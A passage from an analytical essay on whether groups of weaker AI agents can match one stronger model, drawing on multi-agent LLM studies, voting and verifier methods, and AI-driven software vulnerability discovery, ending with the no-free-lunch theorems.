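The group games support the same conclusion. One commenter on Nielsen's essay put Kasparov 300 to 400 rating points above Krush but only about 150 above Alexander Khalifman, the strongest of the grandmasters who shared ideas with her. By the Elo formula, Kasparov would score about 70% against Khalifman alone. Having a day for each move should narrow that lead further, since everyone can consult books and try out moves on a board. The commenter could beat players rated 1,000 points below him while blindfolded, yet struggled against such players in correspondence chess. He would have bet on three 2500-rated grandmasters analysing together to beat Kasparov at that pace, but nobody tested this.

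AlphaGo's victory supports premise 2 only where the lead is overwhelming. The 1999 game is better evidence about a slight lead, and in that game a well-organised group made up most of the difference. A proper test would need many games, private discussion on both sides, and a single player rated about 100 points above each member of the group. If half the games between equal sides are draws, it would take about 26 games to tell whether the player had kept the full lead, which would give a score of 64%, or the group had cancelled it, which would give 50%. Playing those games one after another at the pace of the 1999 game would take almost nine years.

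## One strong language model against many weaker ones

Playing enough slow chess games to test whether a slightly stronger player can beat a group would take years, but researchers can give language models the same question thousands of times. Most of their experiments compare several copies of a model with a single copy. This measures how much the extra copies improve the result, and a better model beats the group if its lead over a single copy is larger than that improvement.

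### What extra copies add

Fermi problems ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody has counted, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago. Averaging a group's answers should help, because guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this with 15 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, which gave about 2.5 million answers to 529 such questions. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high or too low has an error of 1.

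Averaging the answers of thirty copies of a model reduced error by a median of only 1.7% compared with a single copy, and by 5.4% in the best case. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if each copy had been as likely to guess too high as too low on every question. But all the copies of a model usually missed a given question in the same direction and by a similar amount. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.906, so by the effective-number formula thirty copies were equivalent to 1.1 independent agents.

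At that correlation, a model whose typical error is about 5% smaller should beat any number of copies of the weaker model. The measured gains are consistent with this, since a model with 6% less error than any one of these 15 would have beaten thirty copies of it. Because a 6% lead is slight, this strongly supports premise 2, that adding weaker agents does not close the gap.

When agents in teams of five read each other's answers and revised their own twice, their disagreement fell by 93%, but the error they shared stayed the same. Agents that revised twice without seeing anyone else's answer improved about as much.

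Mixing models helped more, and a team of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average for teams made of copies of just one of them. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Among mixtures of five models, the error depended almost entirely on the members' average accuracy and hardly at all on how much their errors differed.

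These models answered briefly, without extended reasoning, and could not look anything up. Averaging also helps more when the copies' answers vary more. It cut one model's error by 21.7% on estimates of the number of objects in a container, although that test had only 15 questions.

Stronger models share errors too. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, had language models infer the hidden rules or conventions their teammates followed in cooperative tasks. GPT-5.4-mini misread 32% of the teammates it had evidence about, and Claude Opus 5.5, the stronger model, misread 11%. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini all misread the same teammate 16% of the time, compared with 3.4% if their errors were independent. For Claude Opus 5.5, the rate was 9%, compared with 0.15%.

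Even someone who always picked the best answer from three copies of GPT-5.4-mini would have been wrong 16% of the time, more often than a single copy of Opus 5.5. A larger group might have lowered that error rate. Running three copies of Opus 5.5 also adds little, because when one copy is wrong, all three are wrong about four times in five.

Copies of a model can do better when they are better organised. In *Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Quamar, Tastan and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of organising copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on six reasoning tests. A single copy got 53.6% of the answers right on average. Four earlier team methods did slightly worse, scoring between 49.6% and 53.4%. The paper's own method, in which agents borrow reasoning instructions from the teammate whose answer holds up best, reached 58.3%. But a single copy of a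 newer model with 3 billion parameters scored 67.5% on the same tests.

### Teams that don't defer to their best member

A team with one excellent member could match that member by adopting its answers. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this when nobody assigns them roles. In one exercise, four agents ranked 15 items by their value for surviving an imagined crash on the Moon. One agent had NASA's reasoning about each item, and the researchers told the others that this agent was the expert.

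After four rounds of discussion, the teams' rankings still had 82% more error than the expert's. Teams that didn't know who the expert was did about as well, with 79% more error, so the difficulty was in using the expert's knowledge rather than identifying the expert. Agents kept proposing compromises between the expert's ranking and their own, and the teams that compromised most did worst. Larger teams also fell further behind their expert. However, because the agents compromised, a member instructed to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

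Those teams used two small models from 2024. Pappu and colleagues also formed teams from various models, including some of the leading ones of 2025, and gave them 100 questions from each of five harder tests. This experiment produced the paper's headline figure, that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member. According to the abstract, these teams knew who the expert was, but the results table shows that they didn't. The paper also calculates the "best member" score in an unusual way, counting a question as correct if any member answered it correctly.

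| Test | Best single model | Team without a hint | Team told whom to trust | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Teams without a hint scored slightly lower than the best single model on four tests, by margins that could easily be luck with 100 questions, and much lower on MATH-500. Teams that were told which member was the expert beat the best single model on four of the five tests. But the researchers chose the expert separately for each question by checking which model had answered it correctly, so the hint contained information that a real team would not have. The table moderately supports premise 2. Adding weaker models rarely improved on the best model's score, although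 they often correctly answered questions it got wrong.

### When dividing the work pays

Agents can also divide a task instead of all answering the same question. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, in which the agents worked separately, debated, followed a leader, or both debated and followed a leader. They tested 260 configurations across nine models and six sets of tasks. Most teams were copies of one model and had the same total computing budget as the single agent.

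The results ranged from a gain of 80.8% to a loss of 70.0%, both relative to the single agent's success rate:

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
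| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another reads the filings and a third studies the effect on operations, and a leader then combines their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few moves that each depend on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. A team used much of its budget on messages about the recipe and the inventory, even though every member could already see both.

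The financial tasks also allow a rare comparison between teams of weaker models and single stronger ones. Single OpenAI models averaged a 46.5% success rate, and single Anthropic and Google models averaged 28%. Working in teams with a leader more than made up for this large gap in skill, raising the rate to 64% for Anthropic models and 74% for Google models. That is good evidence against premise 2 for work that divides this well. However, the weaker models lost their lead when OpenAI models worked in the same kind of team, which reached 79%.

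Kim and colleagues also looked for a general rule. They estimate from a statistical model that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. A good agent leaves less room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination remains. On the bug-fixing and command-line tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent for 15 of the 16 combinations of language model and test. But those results were among the data used to derive the rule, and each combination had only 20 tasks. The key term in the statistical model also loses its significance after a correction for all the data coming from six sets of tasks. The rule is loose, too. In the table, teams gained a little on office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 63% of the time, and hardly anything on command-line tasks, where it succeeded 34% of the time.

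Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer-service agents in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (October 2026). They simulated about 7,950 conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. Either a single agent handled the whole conversation, or three copies of the same model divided the work. One planned and talked to the customer, another operated the database, and a third advised on company policy.

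The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and company, and tied in the other. Its success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average. In two combinations the single agent's success rate was clearly below 45%, so under the rule, a team should have helped. The team still did worse, succeeding 19% of the time compared with 33% for the single agent in one combination, and 12% compared with 34% in the other.

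Part of the loss came from a limit on how much the team could write. When Yang and Shi removed the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while writing 5.5 times as much. The team also had a design flaw, because the planner never saw the descriptions of the database tools. Only about a quarter of its orders to change a record went through exactly as written. A repair raised that share to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment. Their result is therefore reasonable evidence that splitting up a single conversation can hurt performance, but weaker evidence about what a well-built team could do.

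Equal budgets also limit what we can learn from these experiments about the effect of adding more agents. Someone who owns a thousand computers could give each of a thousand agents a full budget instead of splitting one budget among them. That might shrink the penalty for coordination in Minecraft, but the moves would still have to happen in order.

### Voting at every step

The best result for large numbers of weak agents comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that looks hopeless for them. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Working alone, leading reasoning models of 2025 could reliably solve the puzzle only up to five or six disks.

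Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved a version with more than a million steps, using relatively small models that do not reason at length before answering. Their system gives each agent the strategy and the current position, and the agent answers with one move and the position that follows. More agents answer the same question until one answer leads every other by k votes. The system then makes that move and goes on to the next. It also discards answers with warning signs such as a wrong format, because an agent that gets the format wrong has often reasoned wrongly too.

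If all of an agent's wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the vote on a move is the gambler's ruin again, with each side starting on k points. The formula for that contest gives the lead that the group needs:

| Accuracy of one agent | Lead needed for a 95% chance of a perfect million-step solution | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
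| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 50% or less | None is enough | – |

An agent that is right 99% of the time makes its first mistake after about a hundred moves on average. If copies of that agent vote on each move, they can get through a million moves with about four votes per move. A single agent would have to make fewer than one mistake in 1.5 million moves to have even odds of finishing the same task. About four of the weaker agents at each step can therefore replace one that makes about 15,000 times fewer mistakes.

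This is a clear counterexample to premise 2. It also reverses the lesson about long chains of steps, because a small edge in reliability compounds over a million steps only if mistakes go uncorrected, and here a vote corrects nearly all of them at a modest cost.

The task suited the method unusually well. The researchers knew the best strategy in advance and put it in the prompt, so the agents had nothing to plan. Each move depends only on the current position, which is short enough to give to a new agent. The system can tell whether two answers are identical, and the agents' mistakes are rare and mostly random. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to study how reliably language models can carry out long tasks. They acknowledge that a short computer program solves it, so a single agent allowed to write programs would not need a million others.

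Voting depends on mistakes being random. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested step-by-step voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n coloured pieces change places by sliding and jumping. The puzzle takes only (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 168 for 12 pieces a side. Yet o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, could not reliably solve puzzles of that size even with voting. It was nearly always right on most moves, but wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones.

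Voting makes errors on such moves more likely, as it does for Condorcet's voters when each is usually wrong. If each agent is right 40% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, a vote that requires a lead of three picks the right move only 23% of the time. An error on one such move ruins the whole solution, because each agent sees only the current position and cannot notice an earlier mistake.

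Pushkin and Abbé got further by showing agents the hard moves in a wider context. If the first answers differ, their system prompts agents to forecast the next eight moves, some from the current position and some from the one before. It then counts what each forecast implies about the disputed move. A wrong move often leads to trouble a few moves later, which gives the agent a chance to correct itself. With this change, o4-mini could solve puzzles with 13 pieces a side.

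They also found that different models have trouble with different moves. Voting among a mix of models might therefore get moves right that copies of any one model would get wrong. This is more encouraging than the result on the Fermi problems, where different models' errors still had a correlation of about 0.6.

### Many tries and a verifier

A group can succeed even when most of its members are wrong, if a verifier can recognise the right answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250 attempts per bug. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt per bug.

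A weaker model given 250 attempts beat the strongest system available given one, which is direct evidence that more attempts can make up for a weaker model. But the gain was much smaller than it would have been if every bug had been equally hard. In that case, a model with a 15.9% chance per attempt would have fixed practically all of them within 250 attempts. Instead, 44% remained unfixed. The model's chance of fixing many of these must have been tiny or zero, and a better model could fix bugs like these that extra attempts did not.

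The count also relied on the benchmark's tests, which show whether a repair works. A programmer with a new bug may have no such test. Brown and colleagues found the same difficulty in mathematics. With 10,000 attempts, small models produced at least one right answer to more than 95% of the problems. But majority votes and models trained to score answers stopped getting better at picking out the right answer after a few hundred attempts.

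This problem doesn't arise for mathematical proofs written in a language that a computer can check. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. A computer checked the proof, so a failed attempt wasted little more than computing time.

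This is the most impressive result so far from a large group of AI agents, but the agents were not weak. The run shows that using many agents can help a great deal when the model is strong. It doesn't show what 10,000 weaker agents would have done, or whether a hundred of the same agents would have been enough. The origin of the central idea is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with a colleague, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the size of the group explains less of the success.

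### One strong member in a weak team

A strong model can also work with weaker ones instead of replacing them. Its leverage then depends on the job that it does.

Judging can be a powerful position. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, give a formula for how good a judge has to be. Let M be the average quality of the answers from a mixed team, O the average quality of the best answer in each batch, and B the quality that a single strong model achieves. A judge who picks at random gets M, and a perfect judge gets O. The team beats the strong model if the judge captures more than this share of the distance between them:

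s = (B − M) / (O − M)

Suppose the team's answers average 60 points, the best one in each batch averages 80, and the strong model averages 70. To match the strong model, the judge's picks have to close at least half of the gap between the team's average and its best answers. If the team's average falls to 50 while its best answers stay as good, the picks have to close two thirds of the gap.

Maryanskyy and colleagues compared ways of combining answers on 42 tasks. When a judge picked the best answer, a mixed team of models won 81% of its comparisons with a single copy of Claude Opus. The team won about half with majority voting, and 18% when another model blended all the answers into one. Copies of Opus gained nothing from a judge because their answers were too similar. The main result probably overstates the judged team's advantage, because the judges that picked the answers were similar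 to those that scored them. Independent judges confirmed the direction of the results but found much weaker effects.

A strong model seems to help a team more by doing the hardest part of the work than by leading. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on the web-search tasks, strong workers under a weak leader did better than weak workers under a strong leader in all three model families. Mixed teams with a leader scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model.

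Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, similarly found that one well-placed strong model provided most of the benefit of several in teams that answered questions by searching the web. When only the searching agent used a strong model, the team scored 48.3. When the only strong model had a different role, the team scored at most 28.3. Using strong models in more roles raised the score only to about 52.

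A weak member in a crucial role can also make an otherwise strong team fail. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, simulated a software company with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester. The project failed if the engineer was weak, even when the other four were strong. A weak member in any other role lowered the completion rate but didn't make the project fail. Several weak members did more harm than the weakest of them alone, and their effects roughly multiplied, as in Kremer's theory of production. The experiment used older models and repeated each setup only ten times, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern.

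Leadership did matter in teams that could reorganise themselves. Hwang and colleagues let agents practise together, take notes on one another and change their roles. The most successful teams gave the lead to their most capable member, and most of the others took smaller roles. Some of these teams scored up to 25 points higher than a strong agent that had practised alone. The leader also did better than the same model that had practised alone, so part of the benefit came from what it had learned from its teammates. Weaker agents may therefore help a strong one as training partners, even if they later contribute little to the work.

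### Which tasks favour numbers

Whether a group of weak models can match a stronger one depends largely on how often the right answer appears among its attempts:

| The weak model's attempts | What the group needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer is the most common one | A vote | Moves in the Towers of Hanoi |
| The right answer appears sometimes | A verifier or a good judge | Many software bugs |
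| The right answer almost never appears | New information or a better model | Fermi problems that all copies misjudge |

A model can be right less than half the time and still belong in the first row. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes over a hundred different wrong answers, the right answer will win a large enough vote. Anyone with a set of solved problems can check which row applies by asking the weak model each question fifty times. The model's overall accuracy is a poor guide. For example, o4-mini was right on nearly every move in Checkers Jumping but still failed on a few of them, however many votes were taken.

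Using many agents also helps more when each one needs to know little about what the others are doing. One agent can report on a company's news while another independently reports on its filings, and a new agent can make the next move in the Towers of Hanoi from the current position alone. But in Minecraft or a conversation with a customer, almost everything depends on what has just happened, so a group spends much of its effort passing on information that a single agent would already have.

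Where a verifier exists, the choice between one strong model and many weaker ones comes down to cost. Suppose a strong model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts at $2 each, and a weak one in 6% of its attempts at 10 cents each. The strong model costs $3.33 per solution and the weak one $1.67, so the weak model is cheaper. If checking each attempt costs another 20 cents, the strong model costs $3.67 per solution and the weak one $5, because the weak model needs ten times as many checks. Cheap weak models are therefore most competitive when checking costs almost nothing. This can be the case in the search for software flaws, when an input that crashes the program proves that a flaw exists.

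## Many cheap models or one better model in the search for software flaws

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model. According to Anthropic (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company decided against a general release. It gave the model to large technology firms and other organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first.

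AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and fixing software flaws, replied within days that much of this work didn't need such a model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how AISLE tested eight cheap models, most of them open, on two flaws that Anthropic had showcased. For each flaw, the models were given only the function (a short, named piece of a program) that contained it. All eight spotted the first flaw, a common kind of memory error in the operating system FreeBSD. The second was subtler and had been in a related system, OpenBSD, for 27 years. Only one model explained it fully and another partly, while a third called the code robust.

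A reader then asked whether the models could tell when a flaw had been fixed. AISLE ran six of them three times each on the repaired FreeBSD function. Only one called the code safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time.

Fort mainly argues that cheap models can read all of the code, while the owner of an expensive model has to choose where to use it. "A thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere" would therefore find more flaws than a brilliant one who has to guess where to look. This contradicts premise 2, that adding weaker agents does not close the gap.

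Anthropic ran many copies of Claude Mythos Preview, though, so the choice was between many strong agents and even more weak ones. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain that the model first ranked a project's files by how likely they were to contain flaws. Many copies then worked in parallel, each on a different file, and another copy checked their reports. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000.

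Everyone involved had a commercial interest. Anthropic sells access to its models, and having a model too dangerous to release brings it good publicity. AISLE's product works with any model, and its marketing page, *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*, makes the same case as Fort. Semgrep, which tested the claims of both, sells tools that pick out suspicious code before a model reads it.

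### From single functions to whole codebases

Critics objected that AISLE had done the hardest part itself by telling the models where to look. In its question about the OpenBSD flaw, AISLE also hinted at the kind of mistake to consider.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a test without that help. Five models, three from leading American companies and two open ones, had eight tries at each flaw. Given the whole file, they named the right function as their main finding in only 3 of 80 attempts. Given just the function, the three American models recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time, and the better open model did so in seven of eight tries. The OpenBSD flaw stayed hard, and Claude Opus 4.6 and the open model Qwen 3.6-plus each explained it fully only once.

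Knowing the location therefore helped both expensive and cheap models a great deal. However, eight tries are too few to show that a model can't find a flaw.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three models the right files for six flaws linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, and the open model Kimi K2 in none. The third model succeeded once. David and Gervais call this model Claude Opus 4.7, but the version code they list belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025.

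Kimi K2 cost 19 cents per attempt, compared with $3.38 for GPT-5.5. It would match GPT-5.5's cost per success if it found the right flaw just 1.6% of the time, and a model with that success rate would still have a three in four chance of failing 18 times in a row. So Kimi K2 might not be the worse buy. But at that rate, someone would have to read about 70 other reports for each success.

AISLE answered its critics by scanning whole codebases. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple program that gave about 35,000 files from the core of FreeBSD to GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. For each file, the model wrote notes, looked for flaws and reviewed its own findings in several rounds. The FreeBSD scan, a scan of OpenBSD and some smaller tests cost less than $100 in total model fees. FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of the bugs, and AISLE also reported a memory error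 that had apparently been in the code for 26 years.

A weak model found real flaws without anyone pointing them out. But hundreds of its reports passed its own reviews, and AISLE examined only the top 30 or 40, with help from AI coding assistants. Fort concedes that the scanner would probably miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE had found by other means, and he does not report testing it on the subtle OpenBSD flaw.

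### Searching

Many weaker agents are most able to replace one better agent in the search for code worth examining, because each file can go to a different agent and the agents hardly need to communicate. PentesterLab (2026) summarises Eddie Zhang's test on an unpublished flaw. A model running on a local computer found the flaw every time when guided through the code file by file. Leading models found it inconsistently, and an autonomous agent had not found it after almost 12 hours.

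In *Look Here, Then Decide*, De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used three desktop machines to search more than 4,000 software projects for flaws. Simple programs without AI picked out suspicious functions, and a model with only 4 billion parameters ranked them. Stronger models and people then checked the most promising functions and confirmed 187 flaws.

Such a search mostly finds what its designers told it to look for. In a test on 75 known flaws, the simple programs flagged only 29. The small model ranked 16 of the 75 among the top 25 suspects in their projects, compared with about 11 for a random order. The model helped, but most of the success came from the programs that chose the candidates and the stronger agents that checked them.

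### Spotting

When an agent has the right code in front of it, extra tries help only if each one has some chance of success. Two studies differ on how much pooling different models helps.

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 combinations of model and supporting software twice on one real codebase. Together they found 265 confirmed security flaws. The best combination found 160 of these, or 60%, and 38 turned up with only one model. Price was a poor guide to results:

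| Model | Confirmed flaws per run | Share of reports not confirmed | Model cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121 | 15% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 11% | $0.11 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.5 | 17% | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | 6.5% | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 16% | $1.34 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21 | 21% | $0.01 |

Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) found almost no gain from pooling several models' findings. Five models each scanned one project five times. The project had 27 known flaws, each a missing check on whether a user may see certain data. The best model found seven of the flaws, and all five together found eight.

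The two results can be reconciled because Galea Curmi and Wilde could count only flaws that at least one model had found, so a flaw that every model missed does not lower the 60%. Semgrep's list exposed those shared misses, although it came from the hardest of its test projects. The models recognised the textbook version of the mistake but overlooked the same mistake in less familiar places. Running more copies would not fix that, and neither did using more expensive models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found four flaws each, fewer than the open model Kimi K2.7. They found the same flaws nearly every time, while the open models' extra finds appeared in only one or two of the five scans, so repeated scans helped the open models more.

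Better supporting software can also make up for a weaker model. Galea Curmi and Wilde gave four models a more detailed prompt and a map of how the program's parts connect. The small Gemma model's severity-weighted score rose by 86%, while GPT-5.5's rose by only 2%. Gemma still scored only a third as high as GPT-5.5, but the low-cost Composer-2.5 matched GPT-5.5. This is good evidence for Fort's view that the system matters as much as the model.

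### Filtering out false alarms

Running more models produces more false alarms. Suppose 10,000 functions contain 50 flaws, and a model spots 80% of the flaws but flags 10% of the sound functions. It produces 40 correct reports and 995 false ones. Checking these reports with a second copy of the model can remove the random mistakes, but not the ones that every copy makes.

Small models are especially poor at telling flawed code from repaired code. When De Wachter and colleagues compared flawed functions with repaired ones, their model scored the flawed function higher only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Large models have trouble too. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which promotes a specialised model of its own, tested six leading models on C code. Four of them caught at least 95% of the flaws, but at most 58% of each model's reports were correct.

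Organised review can help a weak model. GPT-OSS-20b wrongly reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function every time AISLE asked it directly, but never when it worked inside AISLE's scanner with several rounds of review. Hundreds of reports still remained after the full scan, so such reviews are far from replacing a reliable check.

A verifier, such as a testing tool that crashes a program when it misuses memory, helps much more. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by the weaker Opus 4.6, and all of them were genuine, according to Carlini and colleagues. No similar tool can detect a missing permission check, because it would need information about who should have access.

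When people must check the reports, their time can cost more than the model. In the table, GLM-5.3-Flash finds a flaw for 5 cents and GPT-5.5 for $1.25. But GLM-5.3-Flash produces more false reports, so GPT-5.5 becomes cheaper per confirmed flaw once checking a report costs more than about $9. An expert's time will usually cost more than that.

Even correct reports are useful only if skilled people have time to act on them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of those it rated as serious and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were confirmed as serious. Developers had fixed just 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) found the low number of repairs suspicious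 and criticised the company for withholding details. Anthropic said that repairs take time and that many of the projects depend on volunteers who were already overloaded. If that explains the low number, a thousand more searchers would mostly add to the flaws waiting to be fixed.

### Proving that a flaw matters

Mythos had its clearest lead in showing that an attacker could use a flaw. Each step in this task depends on the last, so a group of agents can't easily divide the work. Carlini and colleagues had Opus 4.6 and Mythos try to turn already repaired Firefox flaws into working attacks. Opus succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times. By that count, the weaker model would need about 90 attempts to match one by the stronger.

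Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) support the same conclusion. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. In one 32-step simulation, Mythos completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16, according to Mosk (2026) in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*. Mythos was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. As premise 1 predicts, a moderate lead in average progress was enough for a model to finish sometimes rather than never. The simulated network had no active defenders.

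Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them of this skill, and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI could not tell whether Mythos was much better at finding flaws on a fixed budget, because Project Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in credits for the search. Anthropic's researchers draw a similar distinction in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), where they say the ability to turn flaws into complete attacks worried them most.

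Fort accepts that this stage may need a leading model but argues that defenders can usually skip it, since they can repair a flaw without first attacking it. That is true of a single known flaw, but when there are thousands of reports, a working proof shows which ones are real and urgent, and so saves work at the previous stage. Epoch AI partly credits such proofs for Mythos raising fewer false alarms.

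### Results through November 2026

How much the stronger model helped depended on how the code had been searched before. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Several other AI tools had already searched the code, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos was more advanced than those tools. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Neither case controlled for the amount of searching.

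Cheaper models kept improving. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes a system that spent 2.25 hours and $1.39 using an open model to find a flaw first reported by Mythos. In June, Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reported that the open GLM-5.2 scored 39% at finding missing permission checks, against 32% for Claude Code running Opus 4.8. The score reflects both how many flaws were found and how many reports were correct. Semgrep's own product scored 53% to 61%. None of these results matches Mythos at proving flaws, but they suggest that a lead in spotting them doesn't last long.

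The most striking result still came from using strong models in large numbers. In November, OpenAI reported that one run of a specialised model had found 948 flaws in the core of Linux that would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. De Wachter and colleagues put the cost at about $1,280 per flaw. They warn against comparing this with their own 187 findings, because OpenAI required a much higher standard of proof and they did not record what their checking cost.

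Mosk provides the best evidence so far from outside the laboratories. After Project Glasswing began, companies with access to Mythos more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology companies without access. Attackers exploited about as many flaws as before, so the share exploited within a month fell by about two thirds. Anthropic had chosen the companies and subsidised their searches, so these figures reflect the effects of both a better model and more searching.

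Mosk also tracked independent researchers who earn rewards for finding flaws in companies' software and had no access to Mythos. After the launch, those who had worked only on the favoured companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it. They were just as likely to stay active, and they reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other companies' code.

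## Why excellence at one task might cost breadth

Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview as a general language model, yet it attacked software better than any model before it. OpenAI found its 948 Linux flaws with a specialised system, meaning one that its developers built or trained for one narrow task. According to premise 4, excellence at one task costs breadth, so the best systems should usually be specialised. People who argue for this tend to run three claims together:

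- No system can be the best at everything.
- On a fixed budget, a system that covers more tasks will be worse at its best one.
- The best system at any task will always be a specialist.

Kelly (2017), a technology writer, starts from the engineering maxim that nobody can optimise every dimension of a design. Within a few lines he concludes that a "do everything" mind can't match specialised agents at their own tasks. Such a mind would be like a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs passably and none very well.

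The conclusion doesn't follow from the maxim, because breadth can reduce a generalist's skill at a task and still leave it better than a specialist. A large hospital might get better heart surgeons if it closed its eye department and spent the money on them. But even with that department open, it may have better heart surgeons than a small heart clinic, because its budget is a hundred times larger. Premise 4 requires that specialists win, or at least that they usually do.

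### The no-free-lunch theorems

There is a mathematical proof that no system can be best at everything, though it depends on a very broad meaning of "everything". Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered algorithms that search a finite set of options for the one with the highest value. An algorithm examines one option at a time and can use the values it has seen to choose the next. Let f be the problem, meaning the value of every option, and let d be the list of values found after examining m different options. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

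Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over every possible f

All algorithms do equally well when their performance is averaged over all possible problems. An algorithm that beats random search on some problems must lose to it by the same total amount on the rest. For example, an algorithm that always moves uphill is no better on average at finding high ground than one that always moves downhill.

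An example with three boxes in a row shows why. Each box may or may not hold a coin, so there are eight possible arrangements. Someone opens the left box and finds a coin. Four arrangements remain, and the middle and right boxes each hold a coin in two of them, so it doesn't matter which one they open next. Now suppose that coins and empty boxes never alternate, which rules out coin-empty-coin and empty-coin-empty. After a coin in the left box, three arrangements remain. The middle box holds a coin in two of them and the right box in one, so the better choice is to search next to the last find.

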